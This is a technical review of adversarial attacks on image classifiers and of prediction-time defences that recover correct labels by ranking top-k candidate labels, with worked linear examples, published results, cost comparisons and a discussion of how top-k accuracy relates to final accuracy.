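# Evaluating adversarial defences that recover correct labels through top-k predictions

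## Background: adversarial examples and defences that act at prediction time

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. Most research on these examples concerns image classifiers, where the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, an image-recognition network that might correctly label a photograph as a tiger cat but label it as a bus after a small, carefully chosen change to the pixel values.

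Some defences make the model harder to fool. Others leave the trained model unchanged and do extra computation on each input at prediction time. A few of these try to determine which label the input would have received before the attack, a task called label recovery or rectification. A candidate-label defence does this by perturbing the input separately for each of several plausible labels and ranking the labels by the results.

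### Scores, confidence and the ranked list

An image classifier takes an image x and computes one number for each of its C classes. These numbers, z₁(x) to z_C(x), are the logits. The softmax function turns them into positive values that add up to 1:

pᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / [exp(z₁(x)) + … + exp(z_C(x))]

The value pᵢ(x) is the model's confidence in label i, and the model predicts the label with the highest confidence. The top-k predictions are the first k labels when all C labels are ranked from highest to lowest confidence. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, has 10 classes, and ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, has 1,000.

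When a classifier's top prediction is wrong, the correct label can still rank second or third. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used Inception v3, an ImageNet network that ranks the correct label in its top five for 96% of ordinary images. Candidate-label defences depend on the correct label still ranking near the top under attack.

A network's confidence is less stable than its ranking of the classes. For three classes with logits 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Multiplying the logits by ten preserves the order but raises the top probability to within a few billionths of 1. Two networks can therefore make identical decisions on every image and differ greatly in confidence.

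### How much an attacker may change

If an attacker could change an image without limit, the attack would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a bus. Researchers therefore choose a way to measure the size of the perturbation δ and limit it to a budget ε. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if δ stays within the budget, the pixels stay in their valid range, and the predicted label differs from the correct label y.

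The L-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single value in the image. Image files usually store each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which papers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all of these values at once, each by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 3% of the full range. A value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, but a value of 3 can fall only to 0 because values can't be negative.

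The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three channels, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the customary L2 budget of 0.5, so results under the two budgets are not comparable. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such distance perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

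*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why such small perturbations can change a network's prediction. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. Although each input moves by only ε, the shift grows with the number of inputs, and an image has thousands. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less because its contributions mostly cancel.

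### Kinds of attack, and five by name

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Papers that propose defences usually test against untargeted attacks because, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a model that resists those also resists targeted ones. The difference also matters for label recovery. According to Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, a target label in which the model had little confidence takes a larger perturbation to reach, which makes the original label harder to recover.

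Attackers also differ in what they can observe. In a white-box attack, they know the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. A score-based attack uses only the model's confidences or logits, and a decision-based attack uses only the final label. Brendel and colleagues' decision-based Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then moves step by step towards the original while keeping the label wrong. On their CIFAR-10 network, it ended with slightly smaller perturbations than three gradient-based attacks that had full access to the model. A transfer attack computes an adversarial example on one model and applies it to another.

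Five attacks come up again and again in the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of a loss L, usually the cross-entropy −log p_y(x), and moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this sort and, after each one, moves the image back inside the budget if it has left. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from a random point near the original image and made the attack the field's usual test.

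*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change to an input that gives it a different label. It treats the boundaries between labels as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that shrinks as the target label's logit overtakes the others. Its parameter κ sets how large a lead the attack aims for, so a high κ makes the model misclassify the input with high confidence.

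AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), combines four attacks and is designed to work without tuning for each new defence. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for a minimal perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a score-based random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack remains the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

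Where these attacks stop matters for recovering the correct label. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so the correct label probably scores only slightly lower than the wrong one. PGD can keep increasing the loss long after the label has changed.

### Four responses to attack

Adversarial training makes the model itself more resistant by training it on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts: find the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of the highest loss any allowed perturbation can cause,

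min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training uses the attack to solve the inner part of the problem and ordinary training to solve the outer part. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version to train a network on handwritten digits, which cut its error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The method lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 98 CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, all trained for the 8/255 budget. On clean images, their accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. The most robust model correctly classified 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones. The average accuracy under attack across the 98 models was 53.44%.

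Detection leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a test that flags suspicious inputs, which the system then rejects. Input purification alters the input before classification to try to remove the perturbation, for instance by compressing the image or passing it through a generative model. Purification usually applies to every input, and Morimoto and colleagues object that it therefore distorts clean images and lowers accuracy on them.

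Label recovery aims to return the correct label for an attacked input. Morimoto and colleagues place their method behind a detector, so that clean images never reach it, and perturb each flagged image again until its label changes. Recovery is similar to purification, since both may perturb the input and both end in a label. They differ mostly in their aim, since purification is meant to produce a cleaner image, while recovery can use a perturbation only as a probe and then discard the perturbed image.

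The usual argument for recovering the correct label instead of rejecting the input is that a self-driving car needs to know what a tampered road sign originally was. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how Evtimov and colleagues put stickers on a real stop sign and, in a stationary laboratory test, made a classifier read it as "Speed Limit 45". Morimoto and colleagues observe that a car with a perfect detector would still drive past the stop sign if it discarded the tampered image. Braking whenever the detector fires is no better, because an attacker could put stickers on a speed-limit sign and make the car halt in moving traffic.

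*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions the scenario in which a vandal alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Designers of these cars must already cope with missing signs and with classifiers that misread some unaltered ones, and a vandal has no reason to keep the changes small. These are good objections to using the stop sign to motivate the study of tiny perturbations. Even so, detecting tampering is not enough to determine whether the car should stop. But a wrong recovered label may do more harm than a rejection, so the case for recovery depends on how often it works against a capable attacker.

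Some failures may be unavoidable, because even people cannot reliably recover the original label of some attacked images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a leading model that correctly classified 7,371 of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images. In a small study, people also misclassified many of the other 2,629. Assuming they would have correctly classified every image that the model did, their average accuracy over the full set is 90.46%.

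### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images x for which the classifier gives the correct label y to x + δ for every perturbation δ within the budget.

Testers cannot check every allowed perturbation of an image. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the number of allowed versions of one image has nearly 3,800 digits. Testers instead run an attack to search for a perturbation that causes a misclassification. If the attack finds one, the defence is certainly not robust on that image. If it finds none, the image is counted as robust, even though the attack may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but not too low, and a stronger attack can only reduce it.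 Guaranteeing a minimum level of robustness takes a mathematical proof, which Carlini and Wagner describe as substantially harder to obtain in practice.

Mądry and colleagues' results for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network show how far the figure can move while the network stays the same:

| Attack, with a budget of 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |
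| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Anyone who ran only the transfer attack would have concluded that the network was almost immune.

Croce and Hein found the same problem when they ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, and for 13 of them it was lower by more than ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 31.4% to 0.00%. One of the two PGD versions in AutoAttack, used alone, left that model's accuracy at 89.48%.

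They traced one such failure to the scale of the logits. When confidence in the correct label is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the difference to zero, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero and PGD has no direction to follow. In a network with 81.30% clean accuracy, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel. PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions, made ordinary PGD far more effective.

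Defences that act at prediction time are even harder to measure. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, note that RobustBench's rules exclude models that run an optimisation on each input, and that AutoAttack is not designed for them. Many candidate-label defences run such an optimisation for every candidate. Robust accuracy measured on the base classifier, the trained model inside the defence, does not carry over to the defended system. A good score against ready-made attacks is also not enough to establish that a defence is robust, and RobustBench treats AutoAttack as a complement to adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence.

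## How candidate labels are turned into perturbed inputs and ranked

A candidate-label defence adds three steps to the base classifier:

1. It runs the base classifier on the input x and keeps the k labels with the highest confidence as the candidate set. If the task has only a few labels, it may keep them all.
2. For each candidate i, it searches for a perturbation δᵢ that moves x towards label i. The search usually works like a targeted attack, with gradient steps that raise the model's confidence in i.
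3. It computes a score for each candidate from x + δᵢ, or from δᵢ alone, and returns the label with the best score.

If an attacker has already altered the input, x includes that alteration. The defence has neither the original image nor the correct label, so it can only compare the candidates with one another.

Most of these defences score candidates by distance or by confidence. A distance score measures how much the image had to change before the model gave it label i, and the label with the shortest distance ranks first. A confidence score allows the same perturbation budget for every candidate and measures how confident the model becomes in i, so the label with the highest confidence ranks first. The two scores can select different labels for the same image, but both rely on the idea that an attacked photograph of a cat still looks like a cat, so it should be easy to make the model label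 it "cat" again.

### A linear example

In a linear classifier, the logit of label i is zᵢ(x) = wᵢ · x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a vector of weights and bᵢ is a constant. Suppose an attacked image produces these logits:

| Label | Logit | Gap to a | Norm of the weight difference from a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, the wrong label that the model now predicts | 2.0 | | |
| t, the correct label | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
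| o, another wrong label | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

The quickest way to make label i overtake a is to move the image in the direction wᵢ − w_a. Each unit of L2 distance in that direction closes the gap by ‖wᵢ − w_a‖, so the boundary between the two labels lies at a distance of

dᵢ = (z_a − zᵢ) / ‖wᵢ − w_a‖

This gives 0.2 / 1 = 0.2 for t and 1.5 / 5 = 0.3 for o. We assume a detector has flagged the image, so a is not a candidate. Otherwise a would always rank first, with a distance of zero. Ranking by distance then returns t, the correct label.

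*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) derives the same formula for attacks, to find the wrong label that takes the smallest perturbation to reach. Attacks often target the labels with the highest logits, but a label with a lower logit can take a smaller perturbation if the gap between its logit and the current label's closes quickly enough as the input changes.

To rank by confidence instead, give each candidate a fixed budget r and use its margin over a as the score. After a move of length r towards label i, the margin is

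mᵢ(r) = r‖wᵢ − w_a‖ − (z_a − zᵢ)

which is r − 0.2 for t and 5r − 1.5 for o. Label o starts much further behind but gains five times as fast:

| Budget r | Margin of t | Margin of o | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 | t |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | t |
| 0.325 | 0.125 | 0.125 | tie |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.5 | o |

A ranking by confidence depends on the budget and on the model's gradients. With a very small budget, the candidates keep the order of their original logits, but with a large one those logits hardly matter and the label with the steepest gradient ranks first. At r = 1 the defence could turn the image into either t or o, so being able to make a candidate confident is weak evidence that it is correct. Several candidates may also reach a softmax confidence close to 1, which leaves almost no difference by which to rank them.

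Ranking by distance also has a weakness. Suppose the attacker also lowers the logit of t from 1.8 to 1.6, with everything else unchanged. The distance to t doubles to 0.4 while the distance to o stays at 0.3, so the defence returns o, even though t is still the model's second choice, well ahead of the third. Ranking by margin with a budget of 0.25 would still have returned t, with a margin of −0.15 for t against −0.25 for o. Limiting the candidates to the top two labels would also have returned t, because o would have been excluded.

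### Ranking by distance: TETRA and CODIP

Blau, Ganz and colleagues, in *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, proposed a distance-based defence named TETRA. They presented a later version, CODIP, at the computer vision conference WACV in 2025, in *Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification*. Both use essentially the same algorithm. For each candidate i, it looks for a perturbation δ that makes this objective small:

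Jᵢ(δ) = L(x + δ, i) + γ‖δ‖₂²

The first term is the cross-entropy loss for label i, which falls as the model becomes more confident in i. The second penalises the squared size of the change, with weight γ (γ/2 in the TETRA paper). Without the penalty, the search could turn a photograph of a cat into a picture of a quite different cat, and the distance to the correct label would no longer be small.

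The search starts from δ = 0 and takes 30 steps of the form

δ ← Π(δ − αG / ‖G‖₂)

where G is the gradient of Jᵢ, α is the step size and Π clips the result so that the pixel values stay valid. Dividing by the length of G makes every step equally long before clipping, so a candidate with a weak gradient still makes progress. After the last step, the defence returns the label with the smallest ‖δᵢ‖₂.

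This length differs from the distance to the boundary in the linear example because the search continues after the label changes. The search also runs for the label that the model already predicts, and that label's distance is above zero too. The current label therefore isn't automatically ranked first, and the method can run on every input without using a detector first.

Because the steps never shrink, δ cannot settle exactly at the minimum of Jᵢ, and its final length depends on the step size α as well as γ. Blau and colleagues tuned both for each classifier. For two ImageNet networks trained to resist L2 perturbations of up to 3.0, they set α to 6.0, so a single step is twice as long as that limit. The CODIP paper presents α as a setting that users can adjust, since a larger value raises accuracy on attacked images and lowers it on clean ones.

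To measure the length of the change, Blau and colleagues compared L2 with the sum of absolute changes and with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. They chose L2, although it did worse than LPIPS for three of four CIFAR-10 classifiers against L2 attacks with a budget of 1.0.

#### Why the method needs an adversarially trained classifier

The gradient of a classifier's loss shows which pixel changes would make a label more likely, and it can be displayed as an image. This image tends to look like noise for an ordinary network, but for an adversarially trained one it often shows recognisable features of the label, a property called perceptually aligned gradients. Following such a gradient towards "toucan" adds toucan-like features to the input picture. In one of Blau and colleagues' examples, the search slightly altered a lorikeet's wing, and the model then classified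 the bird as a toucan.

TETRA and CODIP use these gradients instead of a separate image generator. If moving towards a label means adding visible features of that label, an attacked image of a cat needs little change to become a "cat" and much more to become a "horse", so the distance reflects what the picture shows. In an ordinary network, a tiny and meaningless change can produce almost any label, so the distances carry little information. When Blau and colleagues applied TETRA to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy on attacked images was only about 1%.

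A linear classifier with two labels shows why the objective alone is not enough to correct a prediction. The cross-entropy gradient towards label i is proportional to 1 − pᵢ, so it is always larger for the less likely label. If the search reaches the minimum of Jᵢ for both labels, the less likely one gets the longer δ and the defence returns the model's original prediction. Any correction has to come from gradients that vary across the image space and differ between labels, which adversarial training seems to provide.

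#### The top-k version

The full algorithm runs a separate search for each label, which is impractical for the 1,000 labels of ImageNet. The top-k version is the same except that it runs searches only for the k labels that the base classifier ranks highest. Blau and colleagues used k = 20 on ImageNet and k = 10 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

They first described this as a way to save time. In the CODIP paper they add that it sometimes beats the full version, as it did in most of their CIFAR-100 tests, because it leaves out the noisy results of searches towards unlikely labels. That explanation fits the linear example, where dropping o would have corrected the distance ranking. But leaving labels out also makes the defence fail whenever an attack pushes the correct label below rank k, as Blau and colleagues acknowledge.

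### Ranking by confidence: class-wise prompts

In *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) moved the search for perturbations from prediction time to a separate training stage. A visual prompt is a fixed pattern added to every image to improve a model's output without changing its weights. Chen and colleagues first tried to learn one prompt to protect a CIFAR-10 network on all images. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.92% to 27.75%, and accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack rose only from 0% to 16.9%. They concluded that a single pattern cannot counter perturbations that differ from image to image.

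They then learned a separate prompt δ⁽ⁱ⁾ for each of the ten classes. At prediction time, the defence adds each prompt in turn and returns

ŷ = argmaxᵢ pᵢ(x + δ⁽ⁱ⁾)

The defence ranks classes by the model's confidence in each class under that class's own prompt. For example, the confidence in "cat" comes from the image with the cat prompt. The ten confidences therefore come from ten different softmax outputs and need not add up to 1.

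When Chen and colleagues trained each prompt only on images of its own class, the selection rule worked badly. This training rewards the cat prompt for raising the model's confidence in "cat" on cat images, but doesn't penalise it for doing so on dog images. Each prompt then raises confidence in its own class whatever the image shows. Chen and colleagues call this a backdoor effect, after attacks in which a fixed trigger pattern makes a model output a chosen label. The same problem occurs in the linear example with a large budget, and it is especially likely here because the only limit on the prompts is that pixel values stay valid.

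To make the confidences comparable, they trained all ten prompts together with three penalties:

- The correct class under its own prompt should score higher than any other class under that class's prompt. This builds the selection rule into training.
- When an image carries the prompt of a wrong class, the model should still be more confident in the correct class than in the prompt's class.
- The correct class should score higher under its own prompt than under any other prompt.

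| Penalties used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.69% | 13.91% |
| Selection rule only | 22.72% | 13.01% |
| Wrong prompts only | 40.01% | 25.40% |
| Selection rule and wrong prompts | 57.03% | 32.39% |
| All three | 57.57% | 34.75% |

The penalty on wrong prompts accounted for most of the improvement, which supports the paper's diagnosis. But even with all three, the defence lost more than 37 percentage points of clean accuracy, and the PGD attack targeted the base classifier without the prompts.

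Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting*, reported very different results for class-wise prompting on the same dataset and with the same type of network. Clean accuracy was 92.67%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0.61%. AutoAttack is stronger than 10-step PGD, but that can't explain the gap in clean accuracy, so the training settings probably matter a great deal.

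Their own method does not compare candidates, because trying every prompt is slow when there are many classes. It applies a Fourier transform to the image and learns two prompts for each class, one for the phase, which mostly carries structure, and one for the amplitude, which mostly carries texture. At prediction time it uses only the prompts for the label the base classifier predicts. A successful attack makes that label wrong, so Xu and colleagues also trained the prompts on images that did not match them, with a penalty unless the correct label still came out ahead.

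### Ranking by the lowest nearby confidence

*Improving Robustness against Real-World and Worst-Case Distribution Shifts through Decision Region Quantification* (Schwinn, Bungert and colleagues, 2022) uses a second attack to try to make confidence scores more informative. Its method, DRQ, assumes that a wrong label may reach high confidence at an isolated point, while confidence in the correct label should stay high across a wider region.

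DRQ first sets a search radius ε. For an ordinary model, this is the distance from the input to the nearest point that the model confidently assigns to a different label. For an adversarially trained model, the user can fix the radius in advance. A targeted PGD attack then looks for the point x̃ᵢ within that radius where the model is most confident in label i. If no point in range has label i, DRQ drops that candidate. Finally, an untargeted attack starts from x̃ᵢ and tries to lower the confidence in i without moving further than αε. The score is the lowest confidence it finds:

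ŷ = argmaxᵢ min pᵢ(x̂), over all x̂ with ‖x̂ − x̃ᵢ‖ ≤ αε

According to Schwinn and colleagues, an α near 0 raises the confidence of every label compared with the original model, because the second attack can hardly undo the first, while an α near 1 lowers the confidence of every label. They expected an intermediate value to favour the correct label and chose 0.5 after preliminary experiments.

The second attack does not help in a linear model. In the example above, it cancels half of the budget. With r = 1, the margins fall from 0.8 to 0.3 for t and from 3.5 to 1.0 for o, and o still ranks first. DRQ can do better only where the model's confidence is curved, with a narrow peak for the wrong label and a broad one for the correct label.

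Schwinn and colleagues also found that DRQ must run the targeted search even for the label the model already predicts. When they skipped that search and measured the label's robustness directly from x, an attacker could mislead the defence by changing x's distance from another label's boundary.

### One perturbation instead of several

Two related defences recover a label without perturbing the input separately for each candidate. Neither produces a ranked list.

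#### Hedge Defense

In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) observed that adversarial examples are fragile. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, random noise cut DeepFool's success rate from 41.85% to 34.52%. Noise worked less well against PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, so they looked for a more effective perturbation.

Hedge Defense attacks all C labels at once. It runs 20 steps of PGD on the input, each of size 4/255, to raise the sum of the cross-entropy losses for all the labels, and limits the total perturbation to 8/255. The base classifier then labels the perturbed input.

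It may seem strange to attack the correct label along with the wrong ones. The summed loss can be rewritten as

Σ −log p_c(x) = C · KL(u ‖ p(x)) + constant

where u gives every label the same probability, 1/C, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Raising the sum therefore moves the image away from undecided predictions and towards sharper ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that this leads back to the correct label because attacked images often receive low-confidence predictions and natural images receive sharper ones.

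A sharp prediction can still be wrong, so they also argue from gradients. Adversarial training flattens the loss around the correct label, so confidence in that label should change slowly as the image changes, while confidence in a wrong label should change quickly. If the defence attacks both labels with the same steps, confidence in the wrong one should fall first. In the one network they measured, most images the defence corrected had a smaller gradient for the correct label, and most images it changed from right to wrong showed the reverse.

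They also analysed a linear model with two labels, in which the wrong label's score has a much steeper slope than the correct label's. Moving downhill on the sum of the two scores lowers the wrong label's score and undoes the attack. But this model sums raw scores, while the algorithm sums cross-entropy losses. With two labels, the summed cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives each label 50% and rises on either side, so a small uphill step makes the model more confident in the label it already predicts. Only the random start, or a step long enough to cross the decision boundary, could correct a mistake. With more labels the sum can rise in other ways, so the argument may still hold for real classifiers, but the linear model does not establish it.

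Hedge Defense appears less sensitive to its budget than the linear example might suggest. Wu and colleagues found clear improvements against the Carlini–Wagner attack on one CIFAR-10 network with defensive budgets from 4/255 to 32/255.

#### Re-attack

Hedge Defense attacks every label, whereas Morimoto and colleagues attack only the one that the model currently predicts. Since a detector has already flagged the input, their method treats this label, y_a, as wrong, reduces confidence in it until the model's label changes, and returns the new label. Every label except y_a is in effect a candidate, and the first one that the image reaches wins. (The pseudocode in the paper gives different stopping conditions, but according to the text the re-attack continues until the label changes.)

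They tested three ways of moving the image:

- The FGSM version computes the gradient of the loss for y_a once and moves further and further along its sign. It divides the full range of pixel values into 1,000 steps and checks the label along the way.
- The version based on the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start, recomputes the gradient after each step. It takes up to 10 steps of 0.05 and can change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.
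- The DeepFool version takes up to 100 steps, each towards whichever label's boundary is nearest.

These limits are far larger than the usual attack budget of 8/255 (about 0.03). Their size matters less than it would for a confidence score because the re-attack normally stops long before reaching them.

The theoretical case for the method starts from an ideal attack that makes the smallest change δ* that alters the label. The attacked image x + δ* then lies just across the boundary, and removing even a tiny part of δ* restores the original label. The defence doesn't know δ*, but if only two labels have high logits and the model is roughly linear, it can estimate the direction back to the original label from the direction that lowers confidence in the wrong one. Morimoto and colleagues note that this estimate gets worse when the image lies further from the boundary, when other labels also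 have high logits, or when the boundaries are complicated.

The linear example shows how a third label can interfere. The gradient of the loss for label a is

Σ pⱼ(wⱼ − w_a), summed over every other label j

so it is a blend of the directions towards all the other labels. With logits of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5, the confidences are about 49% for a, 40% for t and 11% for o. The pull towards t has a strength of 0.40 × 1 = 0.40, and the pull towards o has a strength of 0.11 × 5 = 0.55. If the two directions are at right angles, an image that moves straight along this gradient overtakes a's logit with t's after a distance of 0.34 and would do so with o's after 0.37. The method returns the correct label, but only just.

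The DeepFool version uses the distance formula from the linear example. It returns t when the logit of t is 1.8, and o when the attacker has lowered that logit to 1.6.

### What the extra computation costs

Blau and colleagues timed several of these defences on one graphics processor, one image at a time. Each number is the defence's running time as a multiple of the base classifier's. The CIFAR columns are for Wide ResNets, and the ImageNet column is for a ResNet-50.

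| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRQ, all labels | 1,441 | 14,128 | not timed |
| CODIP, all labels | 126 | 1,017 | not timed |
| CODIP, top 20 | | 205 | 133 |
| CODIP, top 10 | | 123 | 90 |
| CODIP, top 5 | 119 | 112 | 90 |

DRQ took almost ten times as long with ten times as many labels. Blau and colleagues left it out of their ImageNet comparison because they considered it computationally infeasible, but Schwinn and colleagues ran it on ImageNet using only the ten labels with the largest logits.

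For CODIP, reducing the candidate set from ten labels to five saved no time on ImageNet and little on CIFAR-100, probably because the processor can handle several candidates in parallel but must run the 30 steps one after another. Once all the candidates fit on the processor at the same time, a smaller k mainly saves memory. On CIFAR-100, the top-5 version could process 280 images at once, compared with 12 for the full version.

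These ratios also depend on the hardware and the code. In the earlier TETRA paper, Blau and colleagues reported slowdowns of 23 to 127 times for the full algorithm on CIFAR-10, compared with 126 to 240 times in the CODIP paper.

Class-wise prompting is much faster because it does its optimisation in advance. Chen and colleagues reported that it took 1.4 times as long as the base classifier, even though the model has to process ten prompted copies of each image. Hedge Defense needs 20 gradient computations however many labels there are, since it adds all the losses together before computing each gradient. The amount of computation a re-attack needs depends on how soon the label changes. The FGSM version needs only one gradient, while the DeepFool version needs one for every label at every step.

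The amount of computation also affects how researchers test these defences. An attacker optimising directly against CODIP would have to account for all 30 steps of every candidate's search each time they changed the image. Blau and colleagues judged this computationally impossible and ran their main attacks on the base classifier instead.

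## What top-k accuracy measures and what it leaves out

A candidate-label defence fails if the correct label is missing from the candidate set, or if it is in the set but ranked below another label. Top-k accuracy only measures whether the correct label is in the set, so a defence can have high top-k accuracy and still return the wrong label for most images.

### Definitions

In the formulas below, f(x) is the label the base classifier ranks first, T_k(x) is the set of its k highest-ranked labels, and x′ is the attacked version of x. S(x′) is the candidate set, D(x′) is the label the defence returns, and P is a share of the test images.

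| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | P(f(x) = y) |
| Top-k accuracy | P(y ∈ T_k(x)) |
| Candidate recall | P(y ∈ S(x′)) |
| Final accuracy | P(D(x′) = y) |
| Recovery rate | P(D(x′) = y), counting only images with f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y |

Top-1 accuracy is ordinary accuracy. Testers can measure both top-1 and top-k accuracy on clean or attacked images. When the candidate set is the base classifier's top k labels, candidate recall equals that classifier's top-k accuracy under attack. The two differ if the defence leaves out the label the model predicts, as it might after a detector flags the image.

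Image-recognition benchmarks allow k guesses because several labels can fit one photograph. In *Analysis and Optimization of Loss Functions for Multiclass, Top-k, and Multilabel Classification*, Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2016) give the example of a landscape that fits the labels "valley", "pasture" and "mountain", although the dataset accepts only one. A model that answers "mountain" when the official label is "valley" has hardly made a mistake. This reasoning doesn't apply when a model labels an attacked image of a cat "bus" and ranks "cat" second, because the image isn't ambiguous.

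Top-k accuracy also does not measure how far the correct label's logit is below the highest logit. A correct label ranked second counts the same whether the gap is 0.01 or 50. Candidate-label defences are sensitive to this gap. In the linear example, the distance ranking switched to a wrong label even though the correct label stayed in second place.

Ties can also inflate top-k accuracy. Lapin and colleagues count an error only if at least k labels score strictly higher than the correct one. If a network is so confident on every input that the computer rounds all but the highest confidence to zero, the other labels tie for second place, and the network's top-2 accuracy is 100% by this definition. Ranking by logits avoids these ties.

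### From candidate recall to final accuracy

The defence returns a label from its candidate set, so it can be right only if the correct label is in that set. It follows that

P(D(x′) = y) = P(y ∈ S(x′)) × P(D(x′) = y, given that y ∈ S(x′))

or, in words, final accuracy is candidate recall times ranking accuracy. Ranking accuracy here means how often the defence puts the correct label first when that label is in the set. If candidate recall is 80% and ranking accuracy is 60%, final accuracy is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. A defence with 80% candidate recall can therefore be wrong more often than it is right. If the base classifier alone scores 50% under the same attack, the defence has made things worse.

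Researchers in entity linking, the task of matching a mention in a text to the right entry in a database, have long reported these quantities separately. Their systems usually have a fast search that retrieves candidates and a slower model that picks one. *Improving Candidate Generation for Low-resource Cross-lingual Entity Linking*, a 2020 paper on the search stage, stresses that the slower model cannot recover an entry the search left out.

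Logeswaran, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Entity Linking by Reading Entity Descriptions*, retrieved 64 candidates for each mention and sorted the mentions by how closely they matched the title of the correct entry:

| Type of mention | Candidate recall | Ranking accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the title | 99.28% | 87.64% | 87.00% |
| Part of the title | 88.03% | 75.89% | 66.81% |
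| Title adds a disambiguating phrase | 84.88% | 77.27% | 65.59% |
| Little overlap | 54.37% | 71.46% | 38.85% |

In each row, the third percentage is the product of the first two. Ranking accuracy is only about four points lower for mentions with little overlap than for mentions that are part of the title, but final accuracy is 28 points lower. Nearly all of that 28-point gap is due to the search missing the right entry.

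Multiplying candidate recall by ranking accuracy gives the final accuracy only when all three figures describe the same pool of inputs. For their best model, Logeswaran and colleagues report a candidate recall of 68%, a ranking accuracy of 77.05% and a final accuracy of 56.58%, but 0.68 × 77.05% is about 52%. The figures don't match because they averaged the two accuracies over four subject areas with equal weight, but calculated recall over all 10,000 test mentions together. Averaging a defence's results over several attacks can cause the same problem.

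Some work uses ranking accuracy as its main measure. *A Read-and-Select Framework for Zero-shot Entity Linking* (2023) evaluates its model on the 6,812 of those 10,000 mentions for which the search found the right entry. It also reports the 68% recall, so readers can see that final accuracy on the full set can't exceed 68%.

#### How much a defence can add

A defence that reorders the base classifier's top five labels has the same top-5 accuracy as the base classifier, because the set of five labels does not change. Reporting this accuracy as a result of the defence credits it with the base classifier's performance.

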